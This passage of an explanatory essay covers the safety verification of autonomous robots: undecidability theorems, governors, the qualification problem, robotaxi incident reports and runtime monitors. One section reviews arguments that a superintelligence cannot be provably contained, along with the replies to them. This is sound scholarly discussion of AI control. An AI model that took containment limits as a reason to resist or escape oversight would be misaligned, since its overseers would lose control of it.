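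Such a governor can handle the robot at the doorway. The robot may consult any module before it chooses "go", but the governor acts last and can replace "go" with "wait". This is consistent with the theorems, which apply only to non-trivial rules. If every robot in a fleet has a governor that enforces a rule, every robot satisfies that rule, so the rule is trivial for the fleet.

A governor also works only if its test finishes within a cycle, the sensor data is correct, and at least one permitted action remains in every situation the robot can reach. If the delivery robot is at full speed with a person 1 m ahead, no command will stop it in time, so the governor has to enforce the safe distance calculated earlier. Blocking actions can enforce only safety properties, because it cannot make a robot do something, such as answer a call. "Act ethically" is harder still, because nobody has a test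 for it that a computer could apply to each action. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's remark is therefore reasonable for a governor that has to assess a robot's future conduct from its program, but too broad for one that enforces a speed limit.

### Railway switches and superintelligence

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses a thought experiment to argue that machines cannot always act morally. A supposedly reformed villain has written the control software for a railway switch and hands over its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is sound, but detain her if some input would make it send a train towards workers on a closed track. By construction, exactly one choice is right, and all the information needed to make it is available.

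She also promises that the software runs in linear time, so its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. This excludes endless loops, but Englert and colleagues prove that the guard's task is still undecidable. For any program M and input x, the engineer could write software that receives a message of length n, simulates M on x for n steps and misdirects a train if M halts within that time. Every run ends promptly, but some message causes an accident if and only if M halts on x. The length of the message has the same role as the number of cycles in the robot theorem.

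The result concerns a guard who must judge every possible piece of software correctly. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and that even "most" programs is difficult to define because there are infinitely many.

A better-known argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagine a program that runs M on x and then harms people. It causes harm exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. They conclude that containment of a superintelligence cannot be guaranteed, even in principle.

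The inference from a result about all programs to a claim about one superintelligence is weak. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, but machines with this ability are not all equally hard to analyse. A computer that can run any program but can only display text on a screen cannot move a robot arm. They also define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. A cautious controller that sometimes stops harmless actions fails this definition, although it might be what people want.

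When the journal version attracted press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety in future AI systems. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a war, but they doubt that similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

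Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that they apply Rice's theorem to any non-trivial property of a machine, when the theorem covers only semantic properties. Fox argues that traits such as intelligence and morality also depend on how a machine computes. A driverless bus with one second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car has not acted morally if it finds the best answer an hour later. Two machines with the same outputs can differ in speed, so a trait that includes a time limit is not semantic, and Rice's theorem does not settle whether it is decidable.

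Fox is right about the theorem, but as he says, this leaves the question open. Other proofs can still show that a trait with a time limit is undecidable. The railway software always meets its time limit, as do the robots in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends Rice's theorem to many properties of how programs compute. For example, no algorithm can decide which programs sort a list of size n in time proportional to n log n.

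Whether a time limit makes the question decidable depends on the kind of limit. If a machine must finish within a fixed number of steps whatever its input, it can read only a fixed amount of input, so a checker can in principle try every case. If the permitted time grows with the input, or if the machine runs forever with a limit on each cycle, the question can be undecidable again.

### What a cautious checker must reject

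No checker can separate all good programs from all bad ones, but a checker can be safe if it rejects every bad program and some good ones. Baldan and colleagues show that if an algorithm decides which programs to reject, and it rejects all the bad ones, it also rejects infinitely many good ones.

A checker that never accepts a bad program must reject infinitely many good ones. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of these exceptions to the checker and have it accept them. The checker would then separate good programs from bad perfectly, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. The same reasoning applies to robots in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model. It also shows that a checker that accepts every good program must accept infinitely many bad ones.

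More specifically, Baldan and colleagues prove that if the checker rejects every program with some particular behaviour, then for every other behaviour it also rejects at least one program that behaves that way. However well a delivery robot is meant to behave, such a checker will reject some program that produces exactly that behaviour. But another program with the same behaviour may pass, so a maker whose good program fails can try writing it differently.

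### Robots that come with a proof

The strongest reply to these theorems is that nobody has to certify arbitrary programs. A hospital can refuse any robot that arrives without a proof, and designers can write each program so that they can prove it correct, which engineers call correctness by construction. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the task is fortunately not to take a finished, highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen similarly conclude that their results underscore the need for correctness by construction in modern AI systems.

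Englert and colleagues would prefer a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but they recommend that regulators require makers to deliver a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Deciding whether an arbitrary program meets its specification is impossible in general, but checking a given proof is routine, and the inspector does not have to trust the maker. If the engineer at the railway switch had supplied such a proof, the guard could have released her.

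Some robots obey a rule even though their obedience cannot be proved, but a designer can choose a different robot whose obedience can be. If a computer can test each action against the rule, as with a speed limit, the designer can do this without losing any good behaviour. The designer can start with any robot that obeys the rule and add a governor that replaces forbidden actions with a permitted one. Because the robot never chooses a forbidden action, the governor never intervenes and the behaviour stays the same. The designer now needs to prove only that the governor works and that every command passes through it. The rest of the program can be as complicated as the designer likes, provided that it leaves the governor enough time in each cycle.

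Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricted classes of programs cannot help with a superintelligence, because such a machine must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input. A governor also answers part of this objection, because it restricts what a machine does with its motors and leaves it free to compute anything. This works for the delivery robot because engineers can express the rule as a required distance. No one can yet do the same for "never harm people", which depends on consequences that may appear much later and far away.

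The reply is weaker for systems that nobody writes line by line. Fox points out that many deep learning models are black boxes even to the people who build them, which undermines the idea that designers fully control what goes into their programs. The makers of a robot with a large neural network may have to limit their proof to the software around it, and the network may still choose poorly among the actions that software permits.

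The consequences of failing the check also matter. If a delivery robot is rejected, its maker loses a sale and can try again. Englert and colleagues describe a harder case, in which terrorists may have altered the software that drives a convoy of cars. Military drones must inspect the software and use deadly force if, and only if, it is malicious. The drones cannot demand a proof from the passengers, and treating every doubtful program as malicious would kill innocent people. When neither accepting nor rejecting a doubtful program is a safe default, undecidability remains a serious objection to letting a machine decide.

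A hospital buying a robot is in a much better position, since it can refuse the robot and lose little. The proof it receives will still depend on assumptions about the robot's surroundings, because the maker can rewrite the program until the proof succeeds but has no such control over the people and objects the robot will meet.

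## Why can the situations a robot will meet not be listed in advance?

An off-line proof covers only what its environment model describes. Suppose the hospital had a computer with unlimited speed and memory that could even answer undecidable questions. It could check the delivery robot against every path that anyone in the building might take, and correctly conclude that the robot never touches a person while moving, provided that nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s. If a child then rides down the corridor on a scooter at 4 m/s, the robot is in an unframed situation, one that its environment model does not describe. Even this computer could not have covered that case, because the model did not include scooters.

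Leahy and colleagues call such things "unknown unknowns" and point out that nobody can model an aspect of the surroundings that nobody knows about. Designers have to rely on their expectations instead, and these are especially likely to fail when a robot moves to a new setting, when the setting changes, or when the robot itself changes it. For example, children who have never raced down a hospital corridor may start racing the robot.

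### McCarthy's rowboat

The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into this difficulty when he tried to write common knowledge as statements of logic. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he considered the rule that people can cross a river by boat. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. An author can add those exceptions, but a critic can always think of another, such as a hawk dropping dung into a diesel boat's exhaust stack. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

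McCarthy later illustrated it in *Circumscription* with a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that seats two. An "inventive dunce" proposes using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. Told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Each reply is logically consistent with the puzzle as stated.

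People assume that nothing prevents them from using a boat except what follows from the facts they have. McCarthy turned this habit into a formal rule called circumscription. Unlike in ordinary logic, new premises can remove a conclusion reached this way. Someone who has used circumscription to conclude that the boat will work must drop that conclusion on learning of a leak. McCarthy therefore regarded the rule as safe in puzzles, where the list of objects is complete by convention, and as a source of conjectures in real life.

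The hospital's engineers similarly assume that their description of people, doors and a top speed is complete. When the scooter appears, their theorem remains true, but they have to withdraw their conjecture that the robot is safe in this corridor.

McCarthy argued that assigning low probabilities to unlikely events such as sea monsters does not solve the problem, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of the strange possibilities at all. They never list the outcomes that would need probabilities. Hazard analysis has the same gap. A team can assign one chance in a million to a brake failure, but it assigns no probability to an event that nobody on the team mentioned.

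### Why this is not the frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had earlier described the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that is painted and then moved. If the only rules are that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position, those rules do not imply that the object keeps its new colour after the move. Adding a rule for every such non-effect would take almost M × N rules for M actions and N properties, so a robot with 20 actions and 100 properties would need nearly 2,000.

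Researchers have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved. In many modelling languages for robots, a variable by convention keeps its value unless an action's description mentions it.

The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to succeed, and a convention cannot settle that. An engineer may specify that the floor in the model has no oil on it, but the real floor may still be oily. Unframed situations therefore belong with the qualification problem rather than the frame problem, despite their name. McCarthy did suspect in 1977 that the frame problem was a special case of the qualification problem, but he had not worked out the reduction.

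Philosophers also discuss a wider version of the frame problem, which is how a machine could work out which facts are relevant to what it is doing. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant. If he was right, designers cannot safely shorten their list by leaving out whole categories of fact.

### Disturbance sets

Control engineers express the limit of a guarantee mathematically. They describe a system by an equation such as

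x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

where x is the current state, u is the controller's command, w is a disturbance that the controller cannot choose, and x⁺ is the next state. They also declare a set W of disturbances. A robust controller keeps the system safe for every sequence of disturbances from W, including the worst one.

The proof usually rests on an invariant, as it did for the delivery robot. The invariant is a set S of safe states, and from any state in S the controller has a command that keeps the next state in S for every disturbance w in W. For the delivery robot, w is the speed at which a person approaches, and W runs from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s. If a single disturbance falls outside W, the proof no longer guarantees safety from that step on, though the robot may stay safe by luck, for example if the child swerves.

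Without luck, the robot starts reacting to the scooter at 3.975 m, and they collide about 0.75 s later with the robot still moving at 0.95 m/s. By the safe-gap formula, it should have reacted at 8.2 m. The obvious remedy is to widen W, but that lowers the speed at which the robot may travel. The last column of the table gives the highest steady speed that the formula permits when the nearest person is 5 m away.

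| Assumed top speed of people | Who moves this fast | Gap needed to drive at 1.5 m/s | Permitted speed at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Someone walking briskly | 3.975 m | 1.5 m/s (the robot's maximum) |
| 3 m/s | A nurse running to an emergency | 6.5 m | 1.16 m/s |
| 4 m/s | A child on a scooter | 8.2 m | 0.90 m/s |
| 10 m/s | A world-class sprinter | 18.4 m | 0.29 m/s |

If the hospital assumes that everyone moves at 10 m/s, a robot whose only driving speed is 1.5 m/s never moves in a 15 m corridor, because somebody could come through the door at either end. A robot that can slow to 0.29 m/s can move, but a 60 m trip takes it about three and a half minutes instead of 40 seconds.

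Adding situations to W can rule out controllers but never allow new ones, because any controller that is safe for the larger set is also safe for the smaller one. If W contains every imaginable situation, only a robot that stands still can be proved never to touch anyone while moving.

A disturbance set avoids the need for a literal list. "Anything that moves at up to 4 m/s" covers nurses, dogs, runaway trolleys and kinds of object nobody has thought of. In MIRI's interview *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents*, the control engineer described the challenge as building abstractions of complex surroundings that allow reliable decisions. He thought it was still an open question whether this is always possible in practice.

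The difficulty is greatest when an event involves something the model has no variable for. Suppose a patient is walking beside a wheeled stand, connected to it by a thin infusion tube. The robot sees a gap between two objects, drives through it and pulls out the tube. It has met its requirement because it touched nobody, and no value of the approach speed would have represented the danger. An engineer can add the tube to the model once someone mentions it, but widening the ranges of the existing variables would not have revealed it.

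### A requirement that nobody can write over pixels

The safety rule uses the distance to the nearest person, but a camera supplies only the colour and brightness of pixels. Leahy and colleagues note that a rule such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian combines perception, decision and action, each described in different terms. For the delivery robot, the three parts might be:

- **Perception:** whenever a person is within 10 m, the detector reports a distance no greater than the true one.
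- **Decision:** whenever the reported distance is 3.975 m or less, the software commands the brakes.
- **Action:** whenever the software commands the brakes, the robot slows by at least 1 m/s every second.

An engineer can prove from the software that the decision rule holds, and can measure the braking. The perception rule is less precise than it looks because, as with learned controllers, no formula specifies which images contain a person. McCarthy made a similar point about people in 1977, writing that they cannot ordinarily put into words the information they use to recognise a face.

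Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, propose "relative verification", which means proving the rest of the system correct on the assumption that its learned parts are correct. They note that someone still has to define correctness for those parts, presumably in terms of probabilities. In practice, developers often use a large set of pictures labelled by people instead of a definition. A detector that finds 99.9% of the people in those pictures meets a clear standard, but the pictures may not include a patient under a blanket or a visitor dressed as a bear.

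Performance can also depend on circumstances that a picture-by-picture score leaves out. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped driverless taxi operated by Zoox and fell beside it. The taxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the software could lose track of a person lying right beside the vehicle when it was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. A useful specification would have had to include the person's posture and position and the vehicle's own speed.

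Designers can sometimes rewrite the requirement so that it does not mention people. A laser scanner measures distances directly, so an engineer can formally require the robot to brake whenever any reading is below a limit. This covers the blanket and the bear costume without anyone listing them. However, the robot will also brake for curtains, and it may drive into a glass door because the laser passes through the glass. Other requirements cannot be rewritten this way. For example, a robot that must make way for an emergency team has to be able to recognise one.

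### Two cases from the official record

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a second-by-second record of what the software did.

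The car's radar detected her 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away. The car could have stopped in about 40 m without exceeding its own braking limits. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 s before the impact, then applied a one-second delay before braking, which Uber had added to reduce the effect of false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

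The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict such a crossing for an object that it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman who was crossing as one, because she was not at a crosswalk. The official probable cause was that the human operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at her phone. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk contributed to the crash.

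This situation was not unusual. Later that year, the city counted 66 pedestrians on this stretch of road in one day, although a nearby musical event may have raised the number. A situation is unframed if designers leave it out of their model, even if it is common. Uber repaired the software so that it keeps an object's movement history when the object's classification changes, which also supports the idea of relying less on categories.

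On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet put out traffic cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said that it knew of no other event of this kind in its operations. Its software update enhanced an existing ability to detect smoke, so the designers had considered smoke, but they may have missed the combination of thick smoke, a hidden emergency and no cones.

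Even when the individual hazards are known, listing every combination of them is unrealistic. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. If these could occur in any combination, there would be 15,400 pairs and 893,200 groups of three to analyse.

A longer list would not prevent every failure, because a system can still fail in situations its designers anticipated, such as meeting a school bus. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the vehicle drove past while children were boarding.

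### What a long record can show

If designers cannot list the situations, they might let the robot meet them and count the failures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far autonomous cars would have to drive for this to be convincing. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability that it covers n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its rate is below the human one, testers need this probability to be at most 5% at the human rate:

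n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Fleets have since grown, and at the same pace the 3,791 vehicles covered by one Waymo recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) would need only about four months. The calculation is therefore no longer a reason to think that a large operator couldn't gather such evidence.

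The mileage needed for verification remains a serious obstacle for small fleets and for software that changes often. The Zoox recall covered 105 vehicles and software versions in use for 12 weeks. Even driving nonstop, those vehicles would have covered only about 5 million miles. Strictly, the count restarts whenever an update changes how the vehicle drives, unless engineers can show that the earlier miles are still relevant.

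A long record can establish how often a robot causes harm under conditions like those it has already worked in. The record is valuable because it includes situations that nobody listed. But the formula works only if future miles resemble past ones, so it does not apply to a city with snow or a hospital with a children's ward. It also gives only an average, so we cannot tell from two hundred million safe miles what the vehicle will do the first time it meets a hidden fire.

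### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statistics can also estimate how much is missing from a list. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this, which Good published in 1953. Suppose the delivery robot has logged N encounters, and staff have sorted them into kinds. If N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

probability that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

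If 50 kinds of encounter appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 0.5%. This is because an encounter picked at random from the log has a 50 in 10,000 chance of being of a kind not found among the other 9,999, and the next encounter should be about as likely to be new. A robot with 200 encounters a day would therefore meet something new about once a day.

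The Good–Turing estimate is a partial answer to McCarthy's objection to probabilities, because it gives the unlisted kinds of situation a total probability without anyone having to name them. It does not measure how dangerous they are, though, and the next new kind might be a visitor carrying a cello or a patient trailing an infusion tube.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the log. If they treat "person with a walking stick" and "person with a crutch" as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If the robot's software records a patient lying on the floor as a bag, this new kind of encounter will be missing from the log. As with mileage, the estimate holds only if the next encounter comes from the same mix as the earlier ones.

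A result of zero would not prove that the list was complete. A kind of situation that arises once in 100,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000. If the hospital has 20 such robots, each with 200 encounters a day, one of them will meet that kind of situation every 25 days on average.

### Restricting where the robot may operate

Many engineers would reply that designers only have to describe the part of the world in which they let the robot work. The car industry calls this part the operational design domain. Leahy and colleagues quote a definition that includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and road features. If the domain is small enough, designers can list nearly all the situations the robot will meet.

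Listing situations in advance works where the operator controls what enters the domain. The clearest case is a caged robot in an assembly plant. Sifakis and Harel say that traditional risk analysis, which depends on listing the causes of danger in advance, has succeeded for automated systems in aircraft and factories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophical critics of classical AI similarly argue that its successes came in narrow domains, such as chess, where the set of possibly relevant facts was fixed in advance.

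The hospital could confine its robot to a basement service corridor whose doors open only to staff badges. The locks would then keep out children and scooters, which the engineers had previously only expected to stay away. Nurses may still run, so the hospital would assume a top speed of 3 m/s and require a gap of 6.5 m, which a long corridor allows. If the hospital also checked that the corridor was empty before the robot moved, and kept the doors locked while it was moving, the proof would need no assumption about walking speed.

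Public streets offer much less control. Uber restricted its test cars in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The fatal crash happened within all these limits. Uber could choose the roads and weather for its tests but could not specify what pedestrians would do.

The contents of a mapped area also change. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported to NHTSA that it restricted its vehicles that same day from operating at times and places with a higher risk of such floods, while it worked on a permanent remedy. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them enter closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA (2026). A restriction can be a quick and sensible repair, but Waymo added the flood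 restriction only after the vehicle had met the water.

Restricting the domain, like widening W, makes the robot less useful. A robot confined to the basement cannot bring medicines to the wards, so nurses have to walk down to meet it. It is also no longer strongly autonomous in the sense used here, because its designers have almost fully described its surroundings. The hospital can compromise by declaring a different disturbance set for each area. The robot could then drive at 1.5 m/s in the service corridor and more slowly near the children's ward, where the engineers assume it may meet scooters.

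Every such arrangement depends on the declared conditions staying true. If someone props open the badge door to move a bed, a visiting child can ride into the basement. The proof for that corridor stops applying as soon as the child enters it, possibly well before the robot's sensors detect anything unusual.

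## How can a robot detect that its off-line proof no longer applies?

A robot can check many of the assumptions of its off-line proof as it works, though nobody can guarantee before deployment that they will always hold. Engineers keep the proof and add a monitor, a component that reports when a running system violates a stated condition. For the delivery robot, one such condition is that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. While this and the other assumptions hold, the proof covers the current journey. If a child on a scooter approaches faster than that, the monitor can at least warn the robot that the proof no longer applies.

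### Why one run is cheap to check

A monitor has less to check than a model checker because it follows only the current run, not every run of a model. The hospital model with three pedestrians has about 2.6 × 10²⁴ states, but a monitor that runs as often as the robot checks its gap handles only 144,000 observations in an eight-hour shift. It does not need to store them, because it keeps a short record, such as whether a nurse has presented a badge, and updates it after each observation.

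A monitor's total work grows in proportion to the length of the run. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, report that this usually holds even for their own specification language, which can express patterns that LTL cannot. A monitor also needs no model of the robot's software. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, considers run-time verification particularly useful for complex or distributed systems that are hard to analyse before they run.

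### Building a monitor from a formula

A monitor has seen only a finite part of a run that may continue indefinitely. The usual approach gives it three possible verdicts:

- **True:** every possible continuation satisfies the requirement.
- **False:** every possible continuation violates it.
- **Undetermined:** some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

True and false are final, because further observations can only reduce the number of possible continuations.

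Leucker describes a standard way to build such a monitor automatically. For the rule that the drawer stays locked until a nurse presents a badge, it works as follows:

1. A tool translates the requirement into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy it. It translates the negation into a second automaton.
2. In each automaton, the tool marks every state from which the automaton could still accept some run.
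3. Both automata read the observations. If the first can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is false. If the second cannot, the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is undetermined.
4. The tool combines the two automata into one table that gives a verdict for each state, so the on-board computer only has to look up the next state.

The table for the drawer has three states. The monitor stays in the undetermined state while the drawer is locked and nobody has presented a badge. Presenting a badge moves it to true, and opening the drawer without one moves it to false. In the worst case, the table's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but the tool builds the table before deployment and most requirements are short.

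The simpler method of monitoring each part of a requirement separately and combining the verdicts does not work. "The drawer is eventually open or eventually shut" is true before the robot has done anything, although each half is still undetermined. "The robot eventually reaches the pharmacy or eventually reaches ward 3" also has two undetermined halves, but the whole requirement is undetermined too. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) solves this by calculating, for each part, the set of all observations that would settle it, and combining these sets instead of the verdicts.

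They also proved that a popular alternative to the table is correct. In this method, the monitor rewrites the requirement after each observation, so "the drawer opens within 25 ticks" becomes "the drawer opens within 24 ticks". The method finds every verdict as early as possible only if the software can detect when the remaining formula has become always true or always false.

### Requirements that no monitor can settle

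A requirement is usually called monitorable if, after any finite run, further observations could still lead to a verdict of true or false.

| Requirement | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch a person while moving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually reach the pharmacy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep the drawer locked until a nurse presents a badge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
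| Always eventually return to the dock | No | No | No |
| Return to the dock at least every eight hours | No | Yes | Yes |

No finite record can confirm or refute the fourth requirement, because a robot that has returned to its dock a thousand times may never do so again, and one that has stood in a corridor for a month may still return. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Adding a deadline makes the requirement monitorable, as the last row shows.

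A monitorable requirement may never receive a verdict. If the robot never touches anyone, the verdict on the first requirement stays undetermined for ever. A combined rule, "never touch a person while moving, and always eventually return to the dock", is also monitorable, because a collision while moving would show that it had been broken. But the monitor would never raise an alarm for a robot stranded in a corridor. Some monitors give more detail by splitting "undetermined" into "currently true" and "currently false", as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) explains. These verdicts describe the run so far and can change later.

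### Deriving the condition from the proof

Engineers still have to decide which condition to monitor. The safety requirement is a poor choice, because an alarm for touching a person would sound on contact. An alarm for violating the proof's invariant would also sound too late. If the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and the gap has fallen below 3.375 m, the proof no longer shows that braking will prevent contact.

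Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, instead check every step of the run. Their method asks whether the verified model could have produced the change between the last two sets of readings. In the notation of differential dynamic logic, the question is

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺)

where x stands for the previous readings, x⁺ for the current ones and α for one round of the model. The formula is true if at least one run of the model leads from x to x⁺. Testing it directly would mean searching through loops and solving differential equations on board. A theorem prover does this work before deployment. It reduces the loop to a single round, solves the equations and eliminates the unknown quantities, leaving ordinary arithmetic that implies the original formula.

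Their main example is a water tank that must never hold more than a maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f into the tank, where a negative flow drains it. The condition for each step is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where x is now the water level and t⁺ the time since the controller last acted. The first part checks that the controller chose a permitted flow. The equation checks that the water level changed as the model predicts, and the rest checks that the level is never negative and the controller acted in time.

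A similar condition for the delivery robot would limit how fast the gap can shrink. If the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and people move at up to 1.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by at most 0.6 m in a 0.2 s cycle. If a nurse runs towards the robot at 3 m/s, it shrinks by 0.9 m and the check fails. A nurse who runs away also violates the model's speed limit, but this is harmless, so engineers would write the model to let the gap grow at any rate. Mitsch and Platzer's more realistic tank model similarly allows leaks at any rate, because a leak cannot make the tank overflow.

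This kind of check partly answers McCarthy's qualification problem, because it tests effects rather than causes. If the robot brakes and slows by less than 0.2 m/s in a cycle, the check fails whatever the reason, so nobody has to anticipate oil, water or spilled soup on the floor.

The condition must allow for measurement error. If each distance reading may be wrong by 0.1 m, the measured change may be wrong by 0.2 m, so the check has to accept an apparent change of up to 0.8 m per cycle. The running nurse might appear to come only 0.7 m closer in one cycle, which the check would accept. Over two cycles the check accepts at most 1.4 m, but the nurse appears to come at least 1.6 m closer, so the alarm is certain after 0.4 s.

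### ModelPlex's monitors and their limits

ModelPlex produces separate monitors for different moments in a cycle:

- **The model monitor** compares the latest readings with the whole model, including the physics.
- **The controller monitor** checks each command before the motors receive it. The robot can discard a bad command before it has any physical effect, so *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* classes such a violation as recoverable.
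- **The prediction monitor** checks whether the invariant would survive until the next cycle even if the motion departed from the model by some stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer tested the first two in a simulation of the tank, with a controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 s the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor triggered a command to drain the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 s, an extra 0.05 litres per second entered the tank. The controller was working correctly, so only the model monitor could detect this. It did so at 14 s, and draining the tank still prevented an overflow because the disturbance was small.

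Without a limit on the size of the disturbance, no monitor could guarantee safety, because anything might happen between two readings. The prediction monitor's guarantee therefore depends on a new assumption that there is a limit to how far reality can depart from the model.

The on-board calculations are modest. For a ground robot that avoids collisions, the tool generated a controller monitor with 108 arithmetic and logical operations in about 23 seconds, along with a proof that the monitor was correct. The evaluation did not include a model monitor for this robot, whose motion along curves has no simple solution. For a car that obeys variable speed limits, an older version of the tool produced a model monitor with 19,850 operations.

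The conditions also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes this gap by generating machine code for the controller and its monitors, and a chain of proofs that the code preserves the safety result. The paper tests the code on an ordinary commercial robot. The robot's safety then depends on whether its physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check.

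A failed check does not necessarily mean danger. In the driving simulator described earlier, the car's motion often failed a test of this kind without breaking any safety requirement. If a hospital robot stopped at every alarm, it would complete few deliveries. Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by making the model more permissive, but then they have to prove safety again under weaker assumptions.

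### Trials of assumption monitors

Ferrando and colleagues used the same description of the surroundings to limit the model checker's search and to generate the monitor. Their example was a cruise-control agent that receives four signals: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that at every moment the car either is braking or will eventually believe that it is safe.

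With all 16 combinations of signals allowed, the model checker needed 949 states and almost 19 minutes. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced the combinations to 10, and the proof then took 355 states and under five minutes.

The researchers then changed the agent so that it could not override the driver. The requirement now held only under the assumptions, because without them a driver who kept accelerating in an unsafe situation could prevent the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, the researchers could cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor recorded the violation as it happened and identified the broken assumption, but it did not prevent the crash. The researchers suggest using such reports during testing to correct the assumptions and verify the agent again.

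In the second phase of their service-robot study, after the off-line proof described earlier, Aniculaesei and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes of a simulated robot. The robot always assumed that obstacles moved no faster than 0.2 m/s, and it began to brake when it observed a faster one within a certain radius. They varied the radius and the obstacle's top speed, and counted collisions.

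The monitor kept the robot safe in some cases that the proof did not cover. But collisions still happened if the obstacle was fast enough, even with a large radius. Collisions also happened when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle obeyed the assumed limit. The simulation had only one lane, and the researchers translated the verified model into Python by hand, a step they acknowledge would also need verifying.

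A monitor can also report how close an assumption is to failing. In *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) model-checked the high-level software of a surveillance drone. They assumed that on each leg of its route the drone would stay within a tube around a straight line and arrive by a deadline. If the tube has a radius of 1 m and the drone is 0.9 m off the line, the margin is 0.1 m. As the margin shrinks, the software has time to react before the assumption fails.

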